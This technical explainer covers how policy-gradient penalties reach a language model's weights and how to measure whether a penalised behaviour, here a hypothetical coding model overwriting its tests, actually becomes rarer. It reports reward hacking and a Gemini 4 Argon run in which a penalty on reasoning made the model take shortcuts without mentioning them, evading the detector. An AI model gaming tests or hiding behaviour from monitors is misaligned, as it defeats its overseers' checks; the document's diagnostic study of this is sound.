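# Diagnosing whether policy-gradient updates move the probability of a penalised behaviour

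## How a penalty is meant to lower a behaviour's probability

In reinforcement learning for language models, the model writes responses, a scoring rule gives each one a number, and an optimiser adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. To discourage a behaviour, developers can subtract a fixed amount from the score of every response that shows it, which should make the behaviour less common. But the behaviour can stay as common as before even when the penalty is applied to exactly the right responses at every step. The fault then lies somewhere in the process that turns scores into weight changes, and finding it requires knowing how a training step uses a low score.

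### Policies, episodes and rewards

A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) in view of the text so far. Multiplying these probabilities along a response gives the probability of the whole response, a factorisation that *Entropy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes as its starting point. Seen in this way, as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt, the model is a *policy*, written $\pi_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for the weights. Whole responses have absurdly small probabilities: 500 tokens at 0.7 apiece come to less than $10^{-77}$. Practitioners therefore work with the *log-probability*, the natural logarithm, which turns the product into a sum over tokens:

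$$\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt and $y$ is the response. A fall of 0.1 in log-probability multiplies the probability by about 0.905, whatever its starting value.

An *episode* is one sampled response, or one whole trajectory of a tool-calling agent, together with its *reward*, the number from the scoring rule. The *penalty*, $c$, is the fixed amount the trainer subtracts from the reward when the episode shows the unwanted behaviour.

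From here on, the example is a coding model. The trainer gives it a programming problem and samples 16 responses. A response that passes the tests earns a reward of 3, and one that fails earns 0. Sometimes the model overwrites the tests with its own version, which its code then passes. Such an episode earns $3-c$, where $c$ is the penalty. The example is hypothetical and its numbers are chosen for easy arithmetic, but *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* describes a similar coding environment, in which Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, can overwrite its evaluation tests. The paper compares penalties on detected episodes with other remedies.

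### From reward to update

The trainer wants weights under which the average reward is high. For a single prompt that average is

$$J(\theta)=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y),$$

a sum over every possible response, which nobody can compute. The way round this is a piece of calculus. The derivative of a logarithm gives $\nabla\pi_\theta=\pi_\theta\nabla\log\pi_\theta$, and therefore

$$\nabla_\theta J=\sum_y \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big].$$

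The right-hand side is an average over responses that the policy itself writes, so the trainer can estimate it from a few samples. Williams (1992) introduced the update rules built on this identity in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* and named them REINFORCE. Lambert derives the version for language models step by step in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. This version also covers agent episodes, where the probability of a trajectory includes factors for the environment's replies. Those factors do not depend on the weights, so they drop out of the gradient and leave only the terms for the model's own tokens.

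One refinement matters a good deal for penalties. The trainer may subtract from the reward any number $b$ that does not depend on the sampled response, because on average the extra term contributes $b\sum_y\nabla\pi_\theta=b\,\nabla 1=0$. A well-chosen $b$, the *baseline*, makes the estimate less noisy and leaves its average alone. The difference $A=R-b$ is the *advantage*, and the update for one episode is

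$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,A\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x),$$

with $\eta$ the step size. *ExTra* (2026) puts the consequence in plain terms: positive advantages reinforce a response, negative ones suppress it, and advantages near zero do very little. To see why the sign decides, expand the log-probability of the sampled response to first order in the step:

$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\approx\eta\,A\,\big\lVert\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big\rVert^2.$$

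The squared length cannot be negative, so the change takes the sign of $A$. This is the basic argument for expecting a penalty to work. It covers one episode and one plain gradient step that is small enough for the approximation to hold.

Williams also proved that the expected update, meaning the average over many samples, never points against the gradient of expected reward. This result concerns reward and doesn't guarantee anything about any particular behaviour. The coding model could raise its average reward by solving more problems honestly while overwriting tests just as often as before.

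### One step by hand

Suppose a policy has two actions and gives the bad one probability 0.20. It computes these probabilities from two *logits*, raw scores that the softmax function exponentiates and normalises. The trainer samples the bad action, the advantage is $-1$, and the step size on the logits is 0.1.

The gradient of the log-probability with respect to the logits has a simple form, which *Decomposing the Entropy-Performance Exchange* (2025) derives for language models: a vector with a 1 at the sampled action and 0 elsewhere, minus the vector of current probabilities. Here that is $(1,0)-(0.2,0.8)=(0.8,-0.8)$. Multiplied by $-1$ and by 0.1, it lowers the bad action's logit by 0.08 and raises the good action's by 0.08. The gap between them shifts by 0.16. The odds of the bad action were 0.25; they become $0.25\times e^{-0.16}\approx0.213$, which corresponds to a probability of about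 0.176. The log-probability goes from $-1.609$ to $-1.739$, a fall of 0.13. (The first-order formula gives $0.1\times(-1)\times(0.64+0.64)=-0.128$, which is close enough.)

The size of this fall depends partly on how the weights produce the probabilities. The two-action learner in Williams has one logit instead of two, so the same step would leave the probability near 0.188.

The same example shows how a baseline changes the updates. Suppose the bad action earns $-1$ and the good one 0. With no baseline, the policy changes only when the trainer samples the bad action. This happens a fifth of the time and shifts the gap by 0.16, so the average shift is 0.032 per step. If the baseline is instead the policy's average reward, $-0.2$, the bad action's advantage becomes $-0.8$ and the good action's becomes $+0.2$. Sampling the good action now also lowers the bad action's probability slightly. The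 average shift is still 0.032 per step, but even in this simple case, part of it now comes from episodes that do not contain the bad action.

When a penalty lowers the probability of a sampled token, the lost probability is spread over the rest of the vocabulary. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) show in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* that the other tokens' logits rise in proportion to the probability they already had. They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, by penalising its wrong answers without reinforcing its right ones. Its single-attempt accuracy on the MATH benchmark rose from 63.2% to 75.7%, compared with 76.3% for a standard method that did both. This is good evidence that penalties alone can improve accuracy, at least where the model's next-best options are sound. When a coding model is penalised for one way of overwriting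 the tests, its next-best option may be an honest solution or another way of overwriting them.

A penalty also lowers the log-probabilities of an episode's tokens by different amounts. In the two-action case, an advantage of $-1$ lowers the log-probability by roughly $2\eta(1-p)^2$, which is the 0.128 above at $p=0.20$ but only 0.00002 at $p=0.99$. Tokens that the policy was nearly certain to write therefore hardly change in probability, and most of the drop comes from the few points where another token was also reasonably likely.

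### Texts the trainer did not sample

A penalty acts directly only on the episodes in the batch. If none of the 16 responses overwrites the tests, $c$ never enters the arithmetic, which becomes a difficulty in itself once the behaviour is rare. Everything else the penalty achieves, it achieves because all texts share the same weights. For some other text $y'$, written in answer to a prompt $x'$, the first-order change is

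$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\approx\eta\,A\;\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y'\mid x')\cdot\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x).$$

The squared length has become an inner product, and an inner product can have either sign.

In the network's last layer, the logits are a matrix $W$ times a vector $h$, the hidden state that summarises the text so far. A penalty on one token in context $h$ changes $W$. If the rest of the network is held fixed, the logits in a different context $h'$ then move by the original push multiplied by $h\cdot h'$, so contexts with similar hidden states get a similar push. Developers want a penalty for overwriting one test file to carry over in this way to problems the model has never seen. But good and bad behaviour can also occur in contexts with similar hidden states. *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization* (2025) uses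 these inner products to score the tokens of wrong mathematical answers by how far a penalty on each would lower the likelihood of the right answers. Many of the highest-scoring tokens, such as "odd" and "prime", belonged to correct steps.

### What PPO and GRPO add

Few developers train language models with bare REINFORCE. Sampling is expensive, so they prefer to take several gradient steps on each batch; Lambert gives one to four as common practice. After the first step the policy is no longer the one that wrote the episodes. Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, introduced, corrects for this with the *importance ratio* $\rho_t$, a token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that sampled it. For each token PPO maximises the smaller of two products, $\rho_tA_t$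 and $\bar\rho_tA_t$. Here $\bar\rho_t$ is the clipped ratio, which equals $\rho_t$ between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$ and stays at the nearer limit outside that range, and $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.2. At the first step the ratio is 1 and the update is the ordinary policy gradient. Later, a token whose ratio has already moved past the limit in the direction the advantage favours contributes no further gradient. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) adds a useful caution, that clipping limits the incentive to move and leaves the ratio itself free to drift. PPO usually takes its baseline from a second network, trained to predict the reward from each token onwards.

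Group relative policy optimisation, GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and does without that second network. It samples a group of $G$ responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Every token of response $i$ receives the same advantage. In the running example, $G$ is 16. GRPO also subtracts a KL term, weighted by $\beta$, that grows as the policy moves away from a *reference model*, normally a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning. *DeepSeekMath* set $\beta$ to 0.04, and Lambert notes that many later reasoning projects have switched the term off.

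Zhu and colleagues think these additions do not change the basic picture, because clipping limits the size of an update but keeps its direction, the KL weight is usually tiny or zero, and the group advantage keeps the sign of the raw reward. The last reason is right for the rewards they used, $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, but it fails for the coding model. There, an overwriting episode with reward $3-c$ has a negative advantage only if $c$ is large enough to bring that reward below the group's average. The other two reasons describe typical settings, and whether they hold in a given run has to be measured.

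### The route from penalty to probability

Put together, the gradient that reaches the weights in a GRPO-style run looks like this:

$$g=\frac1G\sum_{i}\sum_{t} w_i\,m_{i,t}\,k_{i,t}\,\rho_{i,t}\,A_i\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x,y_{i,<t})\;-\;\beta\,\nabla_\theta\mathrm{KL}.$$

*DeepSeekMath* calls the number that multiplies each token's gradient the gradient coefficient. Here it is the product of five factors, which makes diagnosis easier because the trainer can log each factor for separate inspection, and if any factor is zero, the token drops out of the reward part of the update.

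When an episode overwrites the tests, the penalty enters the update through $A_i$, which has to be negative. The *loss mask* $m_{i,t}$ is 1 for tokens that count and 0 for tokens that do not. It should leave out the prompt and the environment's replies, but a mistake in it can also leave out the tokens that overwrite the tests. The weight $w_i$ sets how much each token counts. In the original GRPO it is one divided by the response's length, so each token in a long episode gets a smaller share of the penalty. The factor $k_{i,t}$ is 0 where clipping has removed the token's contribution and 1 otherwise. The KL anchor, which is outside the product, may counteract the penalty if the reference model also tended to overwrite tests. The trainer can check how much the anchor matters by repeating the step with $\beta$ set to zero.

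The optimiser then uses $g$ to change the weights. The usual choice, Adam, divides each weight's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size and mixes in gradients from earlier steps, so its step is not simply a multiple of $g$. Knowing that the gradient is correct is therefore not enough to know how the probability changed. The trainer has to recompute the episode's log-probability under the new weights to find out.

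The last stage is the sum over $i$. The overwriting episode is one of 16 in its group, and the batch holds many groups. The other episodes change the same weights, so each can raise or lower the probability of overwriting through the inner products above. An honest solution that shares most of its text with the overwriting one and has a large positive advantage may raise the probability of the shared text by more than the penalty lowers it. Repeating the update without that solution shows how much it contributed.

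## Measuring the behaviour: log-probabilities of exact texts and rates in samples

To tell whether an update made the policy less likely to overwrite the tests, the trainer needs to measure the probability of overwriting before and after the update. The trainer can either take a saved response that overwrites the tests and compute the probability the policy gives to that exact text, or sample new responses and count how many overwrite the tests. These two measurements can move in opposite directions after the same update, even when both are correct.

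### Scoring an exact text

To score a saved response, the trainer runs the model once over the prompt and response together and adds up the log-probabilities of the tokens the model wrote. Saving the token IDs along with the text is safest, because a tokeniser can often split one string in several ways and the model gives each split a different probability.

Scoring a saved response involves no sampling, so the same weights give the same score every time, apart from rounding differences between software packages. This makes very small changes detectable. Suppose an update makes every overwriting response 1% less likely. The log-probability of each saved response then falls by about 0.01, which can be measured with one pass through the model. The overall rate of overwriting falls from 20% to 19.8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that change by counting, at the usual 5% significance level,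 the trainer would need about 630,000 responses from each version of the model.

A score's weakness is that it covers only one wording. Suppose the coding model overwrites the tests in 20% of its responses, and 1,000 different wordings share that 20% equally. Each has a probability of 0.0002, or a log-probability of $-8.52$. An update lowers the log-probability of one wording by 5 nats (a nat is one unit of natural log-probability), making it 148 times less likely. A plot of that score would make the penalty look very effective. But the wording's probability has fallen by less than 0.0002, and even if all of that goes to honest solutions, the other 999 wordings still add up to 19.98%. Lowering every wording's log-probability by only 0.1 nats would reduce the rate much more, to 18.1%.

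An exact formula connects the scores with the rate. Let $S$ be the set of all responses that overwrite the tests, and $\Delta(y)$ the change in the log-probability of response $y$. Then

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}(S)}{p_{\text{old}}(S)}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{old}}(\cdot\mid S)}\big[e^{\Delta(y)}\big].$$

The average on the right runs over overwriting responses that the old policy wrote. In the example, 999 wordings contribute 1 and one contributes 0.0067, so the average is 0.999 and the rate hardly moves. The exponential has to be taken before averaging, because the mean log-probability can fall while the rate rises. If the log-probabilities of half the wordings fall by 1 nat and those of the other half rise by 0.7, the mean log-probability falls by 0.15, but the mean of $e^{\Delta}$ is 1.19, so the rate rises from 20% to 23.8%.

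In practice the trainer has a few hundred saved responses rather than all of $S$. They are unlikely to include wordings that the old policy almost never wrote, so if the new policy has started producing one of these, the average won't reflect the change.

Long responses bring a further complication. In a response of 500 tokens, perhaps 40 make up the *behaviour span*, the part where the overwriting takes place. The score of the whole response can drop by 3 nats because the model now phrases its opening remarks differently. A separate sum over the span avoids this, but it takes the text before the span as given, so it cannot show whether the model reaches that point less often. Both sums come out of the same pass, and the trainer may as well keep both. (Scoring the rest of a behaviour after forcing its first few tokens is a different test, with a different purpose.)

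### Counting in samples

A sampled rate takes in all wordings at once, including those that nobody thought of saving. The price is noise. If $k$ of $n$ responses are *hits*, meaning that they show the behaviour, the estimate is $\hat p=k/n$, with a standard error of about $\sqrt{\hat p(1-\hat p)/n}$. For 60 hits in 300 responses this is 2.3 percentage points. With no hits at all the formula gives an error of zero, which is absurd. The Wilson interval copes better with low counts, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use it for directly sampled text:

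$$\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\;\pm\; z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

where $z=1.96$ for 95% confidence.

| Hits | Responses | Observed rate | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 0% | 0% to 1.3% |
| 3 | 300 | 1% | 0.3% to 2.9% |
| 60 | 300 | 20% | 15.9% to 24.9% |
| 600 | 3,000 | 20% | 18.6% to 21.5% |

When a sample contains no hits, a simpler calculation gives an upper limit on the true rate. If the true rate is $p$, then 300 independent responses contain no hit with probability $(1-p)^{300}$. This is 5% when $p$ is 0.99%, so 0 hits in 300 still allows a true rate of up to about 1%. For $n$ responses with no hits, the limit is close to $3/n$. (The table gives a slightly higher figure because a two-sided interval leaves only 2.5% above its upper end.) A trainer who reports that the behaviour has disappeared after 300 clean responses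 may therefore have a model that still overwrites the tests once in every hundred attempts.

Comparing two checkpoints is even harder. If the behaviour appears in 60 of 300 samples at the first checkpoint and 48 of 300 at the second, the measured rate falls by 4 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 6 points either way. The fall may be due to the penalty or only to sampling noise.

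These calculations assume independent responses and ignore the choice of prompts, which can matter more than the counting error. Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *PosteriorBench*, sampled 50 million responses to each of 20 ordinary user prompts from Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small open-weight model. The model put a Chinese character into 0.35% of its replies to a request for a presentation about text-to-image models, and into 10.2% of its replies to a question about the mascot of the Tokyo Skytree. Mentions of ChatGPT varied by a factor of about 360 between prompts. An estimate from 300 responses can therefore be much less precise than it seems. Suppose the responses come from ten programming problems, thirty from each, and the model overwrites the tests 40% of the time on half of all problems and never on the rest. As an estimate for new problems, the average then has a standard error of 6.6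 percentage points, instead of the 2.3 expected from independent responses. Using more problems, with fewer responses to each, reduces this error. When comparing checkpoints, the trainer should use the same problems throughout, so that differences between problems largely cancel.

Sampling temperature also changes the rate. It divides the logits before the softmax, and values below 1 favour the most likely tokens. If a single choice between two actions decides whether the model overwrites the tests, a 20% probability of overwriting them at temperature 1 becomes 12% at 0.7 and 6% at 0.5. At temperature 0 the model always takes the more likely action, so the behaviour disappears from the samples even though the weights have not changed. Xun and colleagues sampled at temperature 1 and did not cut off unlikely tokens. Under those settings, sampled rates and ordinary log-probabilities describe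 the same distribution.

### What the detector leaves out

To measure a rate in samples, a person or a classifier has to label which responses show the behaviour. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of real cases and wrongly flags 2% of responses without the behaviour. A true rate of 20% is then measured as 19.6%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancel. A true rate of 1% is measured as 2.9%, and most of the flagged responses are false positives. A penalty that works very well can therefore appear to stall at around 2%, since false positives keep the measured rate near that level even as the true rate approaches zero.

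Missed cases distort the measurement more when training changes which cases the detector misses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run that accidentally applied a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, measured by how often related terms appeared, while solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

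A trainer who measured the behaviour by searching the reasoning for such terms would have reported a large success. But if the number of shortcuts grew in line with the features of the solutions, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. In a similar Google run, after the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the drop in mentions.

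For the coding model, this is a reason to count overwritten files instead of remarks about overwriting, and to keep one detector out of training, since a policy can learn to avoid whatever triggers the penalty. Google says it similarly avoids using its own monitors' outputs as a training signal, in a statement quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*.

### Behaviours too rare to count

The relative standard error of a count is roughly one divided by the square root of the count. Reducing it to 5% therefore takes about 400 occurrences, which means sampling about 40 million responses if the behaviour occurs once in 100,000. This problem arises when a penalty has nearly worked, or when a behaviour is so harmful that even a tiny rate matters, but not when a coding model overwrites the tests a fifth of the time.

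Early research on the question was narrow. Wu and Hilton's work of 2024, as Dorman and colleagues describe it, estimated the probability of a single rare token as the prompt varied. Methods from 2026 deal with whole responses, and many of them rely on *importance sampling*. The trainer draws from some other sampler $q$ that shows the behaviour often, and corrects for having done so:

$$p(S)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\,\mathbf{1}[y\in S]\right].$$

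The indicator $\mathbf{1}[y\in S]$ is 1 for a hit and 0 otherwise. Both probabilities in the fraction come from exact-text scoring, so the estimate combines scoring with sampling. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) obtain $q$ by *activation steering*, which adds a vector to the model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They sample from this less safe version and reweight the answers to match the original model's distribution.

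The formula is exact, but an estimate from a finite sample can be far off if $q$ produces some form of the behaviour too rarely. Suppose the model overwrites the tests in two ways, by editing the test file with probability 0.0001 and by replacing the test runner with probability 0.0009. The true rate is 0.001. The sampler $q$ edits the file half the time and replaces the runner once in 10,000 responses. About nine in ten samples of 1,000 responses from $q$ include no runner replacements, and they give an estimate of about 0.0001, ten times too low. These samples don't look suspicious, because about 500 of the 1,000 responses overwrite the tests. Most of the remaining samples include one runner replacement, which has a weight of 9 and makes the estimate about nine times too high.

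PosteriorBench, which Xun and colleagues published in November 2026, tests how closely such samplers' examples of a behaviour match the model's own. The researchers labelled their billion responses, each at most 50 tokens long, for seven behaviours that a text-matching rule can recognise, such as profanity or a mention of goblins. They then chose 21 combinations of prompt and behaviour in which the behaviour's rate ranged from about 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10. Since they had real examples of every behaviour, they could compute how far the distribution of each sampler's hits was from the real one. Their main measure is the forward Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of nats by which the real examples' log-probability is lower under the sampler than under the real distribution, with each example's contribution capped at 50.

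No method gave a faithful sampler with few model passes. One of the harder cases was profanity in reply to a question about the phrase "get sandbagged". The model swears in about 56 of every million replies to that question. The best system prompt found by an automatic selection rule left a divergence of 25.1 nats and took 19,000 model passes. At 25 nats, a real example is typically about 70 billion times less likely under the sampler than it should be. Steering left a divergence of 50 nats, the cap. A copy of the model fine-tuned on real examples reduced the divergence to 3.1 nats but took 3.7 million passes.

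That last figure is less impressive for somebody who only wants the rate, because three quarters of the fine-tuning budget goes on drawing responses from the original model to look for examples. Here that means about 2.8 million responses, which should contain about 156 hits, and counting those would already give the rate to within about 8%. Across all 21 tasks, methods that need no training stopped improving much beyond 100,000 passes, and fine-tuning caught up with them after about a million. Samplers with lower divergence gave more accurate rates. Letting the biased sampler influence only the first tokens, and having the original model finish the response, takes little extra compute and helped every method to which Xun and colleagues applied it.

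Weighted ensemble sampling does not need a second sampler. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, October 2026) adapts the method from physics simulations. The original model generates many responses in parallel. At intervals, the algorithm pauses generation, sorts the unfinished texts into groups, and makes extra copies of those that seem likely to lead to the behaviour.

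Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them look promising. The algorithm fills half of the 1,000 places with copies of those ten. The ten had a total weight of 0.01, so each of the 500 copies gets 0.00002. The other 500 places go to responses selected from the remaining 990, which share a weight of 0.99. If 25 of the promising copies go on to overwrite the tests and none of the other responses do, the estimated rate is $25\times0.00002=0.0005$. Copying doesn't change the total weight of each group, so the estimate is right on average however the algorithm forms its groups, although poor grouping makes it noisier.

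Liu and colleagues' estimates were still noisy. They measured how often TinyStories-33M, a tiny model trained on children's stories, turns one particular opening into a toxic story. With 14,336 samples per run, and groups based at first on the model's internal representations, the best versions averaged within 1% to 4% of the reference rate of 0.0000124 over 40 runs. That reference rests on just 13 toxic stories in 1,048,576 direct samples, which leaves it uncertain by a factor of nearly two in either direction, so agreement to within 1% is partly luck. Single runs also varied widely, with a standard deviation larger than the rate itself. The method improved on direct sampling by a factor of 2.16 at best. Grouping by toxicity score alone was worse than direct sampling, with a factor of 0.38.

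The method has a clearer advantage when developers change their definition of misbehaviour after sampling. For another story opening, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold from 5 to 3 after sampling, which raised the reference rate from 0.000044 to 0.00029. Three of their four weighted-ensemble variants, reusing the old samples, gave estimates within about 2% of the new rate, and the fourth was 14% too high. Two methods that had tuned a sampler to the old definition gave estimates about 60% too low. This advantage is useful because definitions of misbehaviour do get revised during a project. For a trainer who only needs to know whether a rate has dropped from 20% to 10%, plain counting is still better.

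### A pair of measurements and how to read it

A workable routine combines a *scoring set* with a sampled rate. The scoring set is fixed and contains a few hundred saved episodes that overwrite the tests, drawn at random from the starting policy's hits on many different problems, and a similar number of honest episodes for comparison. The trainer recomputes their log-probabilities at every update, which takes little compute, and records the average of $e^{\Delta}$ over the overwriting episodes as well as the individual changes. The trainer also periodically samples about 3,000 fresh responses to a fixed list of problems, using the training settings, and counts the hits. The honest episodes help to separate an effect on overwriting from general drift. If they have lost as much log-probability as the overwriting episodes, the policy has become less likely to produce its old texts in general,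 and the penalty explains little of the drop.

Suppose the average of $e^{\Delta}$ is 0.5, which predicts a fall from 20% to 10%, but the sampled rate stays at 20%. Most likely the policy has switched to wordings that aren't in the scoring set. The trainer can check by using the old weights to score the new samples that show the behaviour. If the old policy gave them much lower probabilities than the new one does, typically by several nats, then new ways of overwriting have replaced the old ones, and some of these samples belong in the scoring set.

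If the sampled rate falls but the log-probabilities of the saved episodes do not, the measurements are usually at fault. By the formula above, the rate cannot fall much in this case, provided the same detector was used to select the episodes and to measure the rate. A drop from 20% to 10% therefore suggests that the two procedures differ, for instance in temperature, system prompt or length limit. The sampler may also be using a different copy of the weights from the one the trainer used for scoring.

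Even when both figures fall, the policy may have learned to evade the detector. In that case, the texts that the detector recognises have become less likely, but the behaviour continues in a form that neither figure covers. Google's run could have looked like this to anyone who relied on the written reasoning. To check for missed cases, the trainer can take a random sample of 300 responses that the detector passed and inspect by hand what each one did to the test files. If none of them overwrote the tests, probably no more than about 1% of the passed responses are missed cases.

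## Re-scoring episodes before and after each update

Comparing two checkpoints a hundred updates apart can show that overwriting became less likely, but not which updates lowered its probability and which raised it. To find that out, the trainer has to score the same texts immediately before and after a single update and record $\Delta(y)$, the change in each text's log-probability. Ren and Sutherland (2024) analyse fine-tuning with the same quantity in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*.

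### The scoring set and the log

To the overwriting and honest episodes already in the scoring set, the trainer adds overwriting episodes on problems kept out of training. These held-out episodes show whether an update's effect reaches problems that the trainer never penalised. The honest responses should answer the same problems as the penalised episodes, so that the log shows whether an update separates bad from good on the same prompt. Besides the prompt and the token IDs, the trainer saves the positions where the behaviour span starts and ends. The log then takes five steps:

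1. Score every text in the set, token by token, together with the episodes in the current batch.
2. Let the optimiser take one step.
3. Score the same token IDs again, with the same software and the same grouping into batches.
4. Subtract the old log-probabilities from the new ones, and add up the differences over the whole episode and over the span.
5. Store both sums next to the episode's advantage and the span tokens' masks, importance ratios and clipping flags.

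The log should include the current batch because the basic argument for a penalty, that the change in an episode's probability has the same sign as its advantage, applies only to episodes in the update. One batch is often used for several optimiser steps. For instance, in *Closing the BF16–FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding*, Nazemi, Rybakov and colleagues (2026) take four steps on each batch of 4,096 responses. Scoring after each step helps to catch clipping, which normally has no effect until the second step.

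The span needs its own sum because a change in how the model opens can by itself change the episode's total. In agent episodes, the tool's replies stay in the context but are left out of both sums. *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) follows the same convention.

### Separating the update from noise and drift

Scoring the whole set twice with the same weights shows how much the scores vary without an update. The second pass should group the texts into different batches, because GPU software may add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes, and rounding makes the sum depend on that order. If most differences between the passes are around 0.02 nats, a change of 0.01 in one text after an update is not evidence that the update affected it.

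Using different software for the "before" and "after" scores causes larger errors. Most RL systems sample with one engine and compute gradients with another, and the two assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same weights. *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore separates an update ratio, which compares new and old weights in the training engine, from a mismatch ratio, which compares the two engines at the old weights. A trainer who takes the "before" score from the sampler's records and computes the "after" score in the training engine measures the product of the two ratios. In the experiments reported in *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates* (Gao and Gao, 2026), the mismatch was about 0.01 nats per token. Independent errors of that size add up to roughly 0.3 nats over 500 tokens, which might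 be as large as the change from a real update.

At every step, the open-source training framework verl logs the average mismatch and several related metrics, which *End-to-End MXFP8 Reinforcement Learning on Blackwell* (2026) lists. A small average can hide large mismatches on a few tokens. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports small averages alongside single tokens on which the engines differed by nearly 1 nat. The same paper re-scored past episodes after updates, over the first ten steps of training Qwen3-1.7B on school mathematics problems. The log-probabilities of 17.3% of the tokens moved against the sign of their advantage. With a sampler that matched the training engine bit for bit, none did. Theory doesn't guarantee that result, because other episodes in a batch can also push a token's probability the wrong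 way, so anyone training with matched engines should still expect some tokens to move against their advantage.

Rounding can hide an update completely. The optimiser stores the weights as 32-bit numbers (fp32), while the sampler usually uses a 16-bit copy (bf16), which has far fewer digits. In the model that Nazemi and colleagues studied, a typical weight needs to move by about 0.00006 before its rounded value changes, and one optimiser step moves it by about 0.000001. After the first step, 99.42% of the rounded weights were unchanged. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) point out in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that the small changes do accumulate in the fp32 copy, but these changes reach the bf16 copy only over many steps.

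Gao and Gao show how misleading this can be. On 64 logic puzzles, a single optimiser step raised the accuracy of an fp32 sampler from 0.17 to 0.84, while the bf16 sampler stayed at 0.19 for three steps. Such a large jump from one step is unusual. In one of their longer runs, a corrected sampler took about twenty steps to reach 0.79 on held-out puzzles. Comparing the engines does not reveal the problem, since both normally compute with rounded weights. When an update seems to do nothing, the trainer should rescore the texts with the fp32 weights, running the whole forward pass in fp32.

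Drift is harder to remove. As RL concentrates a policy's probability on its most likely tokens, saved texts that follow those tokens become more likely and texts that depart from them become less likely, whether or not anyone penalised them. The effect grows with length, so a downward drift of 0.001 nats per token lowers the log-probability of a 500-token episode by 0.5 nats and that of a 100-token episode by only 0.1. The trainer can compare overwriting and honest texts of similar length, record both the total and per-token change, and also score some responses to unrelated prompts where there are no tests to overwrite. Plotting the entropy and average length of fresh samples alongside the log shows when drift speeds up.

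The scoring set also ages. Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, follows a fixed set of texts through other kinds of fine-tuning but gives up the method for GRPO, where the policy keeps producing new responses to learn from. A fixed set still works over short stretches, and its own scores show when it has become too old. Give each saved episode the weight $w=\pi_t(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)$, its probability now divided by its probability when the trainer saved it. The set is then worth about

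$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}$$

fresh episodes. If the logarithms of the weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 nat, 300 episodes are worth about 110. At 2 nats they are worth only five or six, and the trainer should draw a new set. The old set is worth keeping as a separate series, because joining the two averages into one line would create a jump that no update caused.

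### Four patterns in the log

The changes in this table are invented per-episode averages, in nats, with a noise level of about 0.02. "Penalised" means the overwriting episodes in the first update's batch.

| Pattern | Penalised, after 1 update | Honest, same problems, after 1 update | Held-out overwriting, after 1 update | Penalised, after 20 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing moves | 0.00 | +0.01 | 0.00 | −0.01 |
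| Only the penalised texts fall | −0.40 | +0.03 | −0.01 | −0.42 |
| Penalised and good texts fall together | −0.40 | −0.36 | −0.33 | −3.10 |
| The texts fall and later recover | −0.40 | +0.05 | −0.25 | +0.10 |

If the probabilities of the span tokens don't change after an update, the stored factors for those tokens can help identify the cause. An advantage near zero suggests a problem with reward standardisation, and a mask value of zero suggests a problem with the loss mask. If both values look right, the penalty may be spread over too many tokens in a long response, or rounding may have hidden the change. Clipping can be the cause at later steps on the same batch, but rarely at the first.

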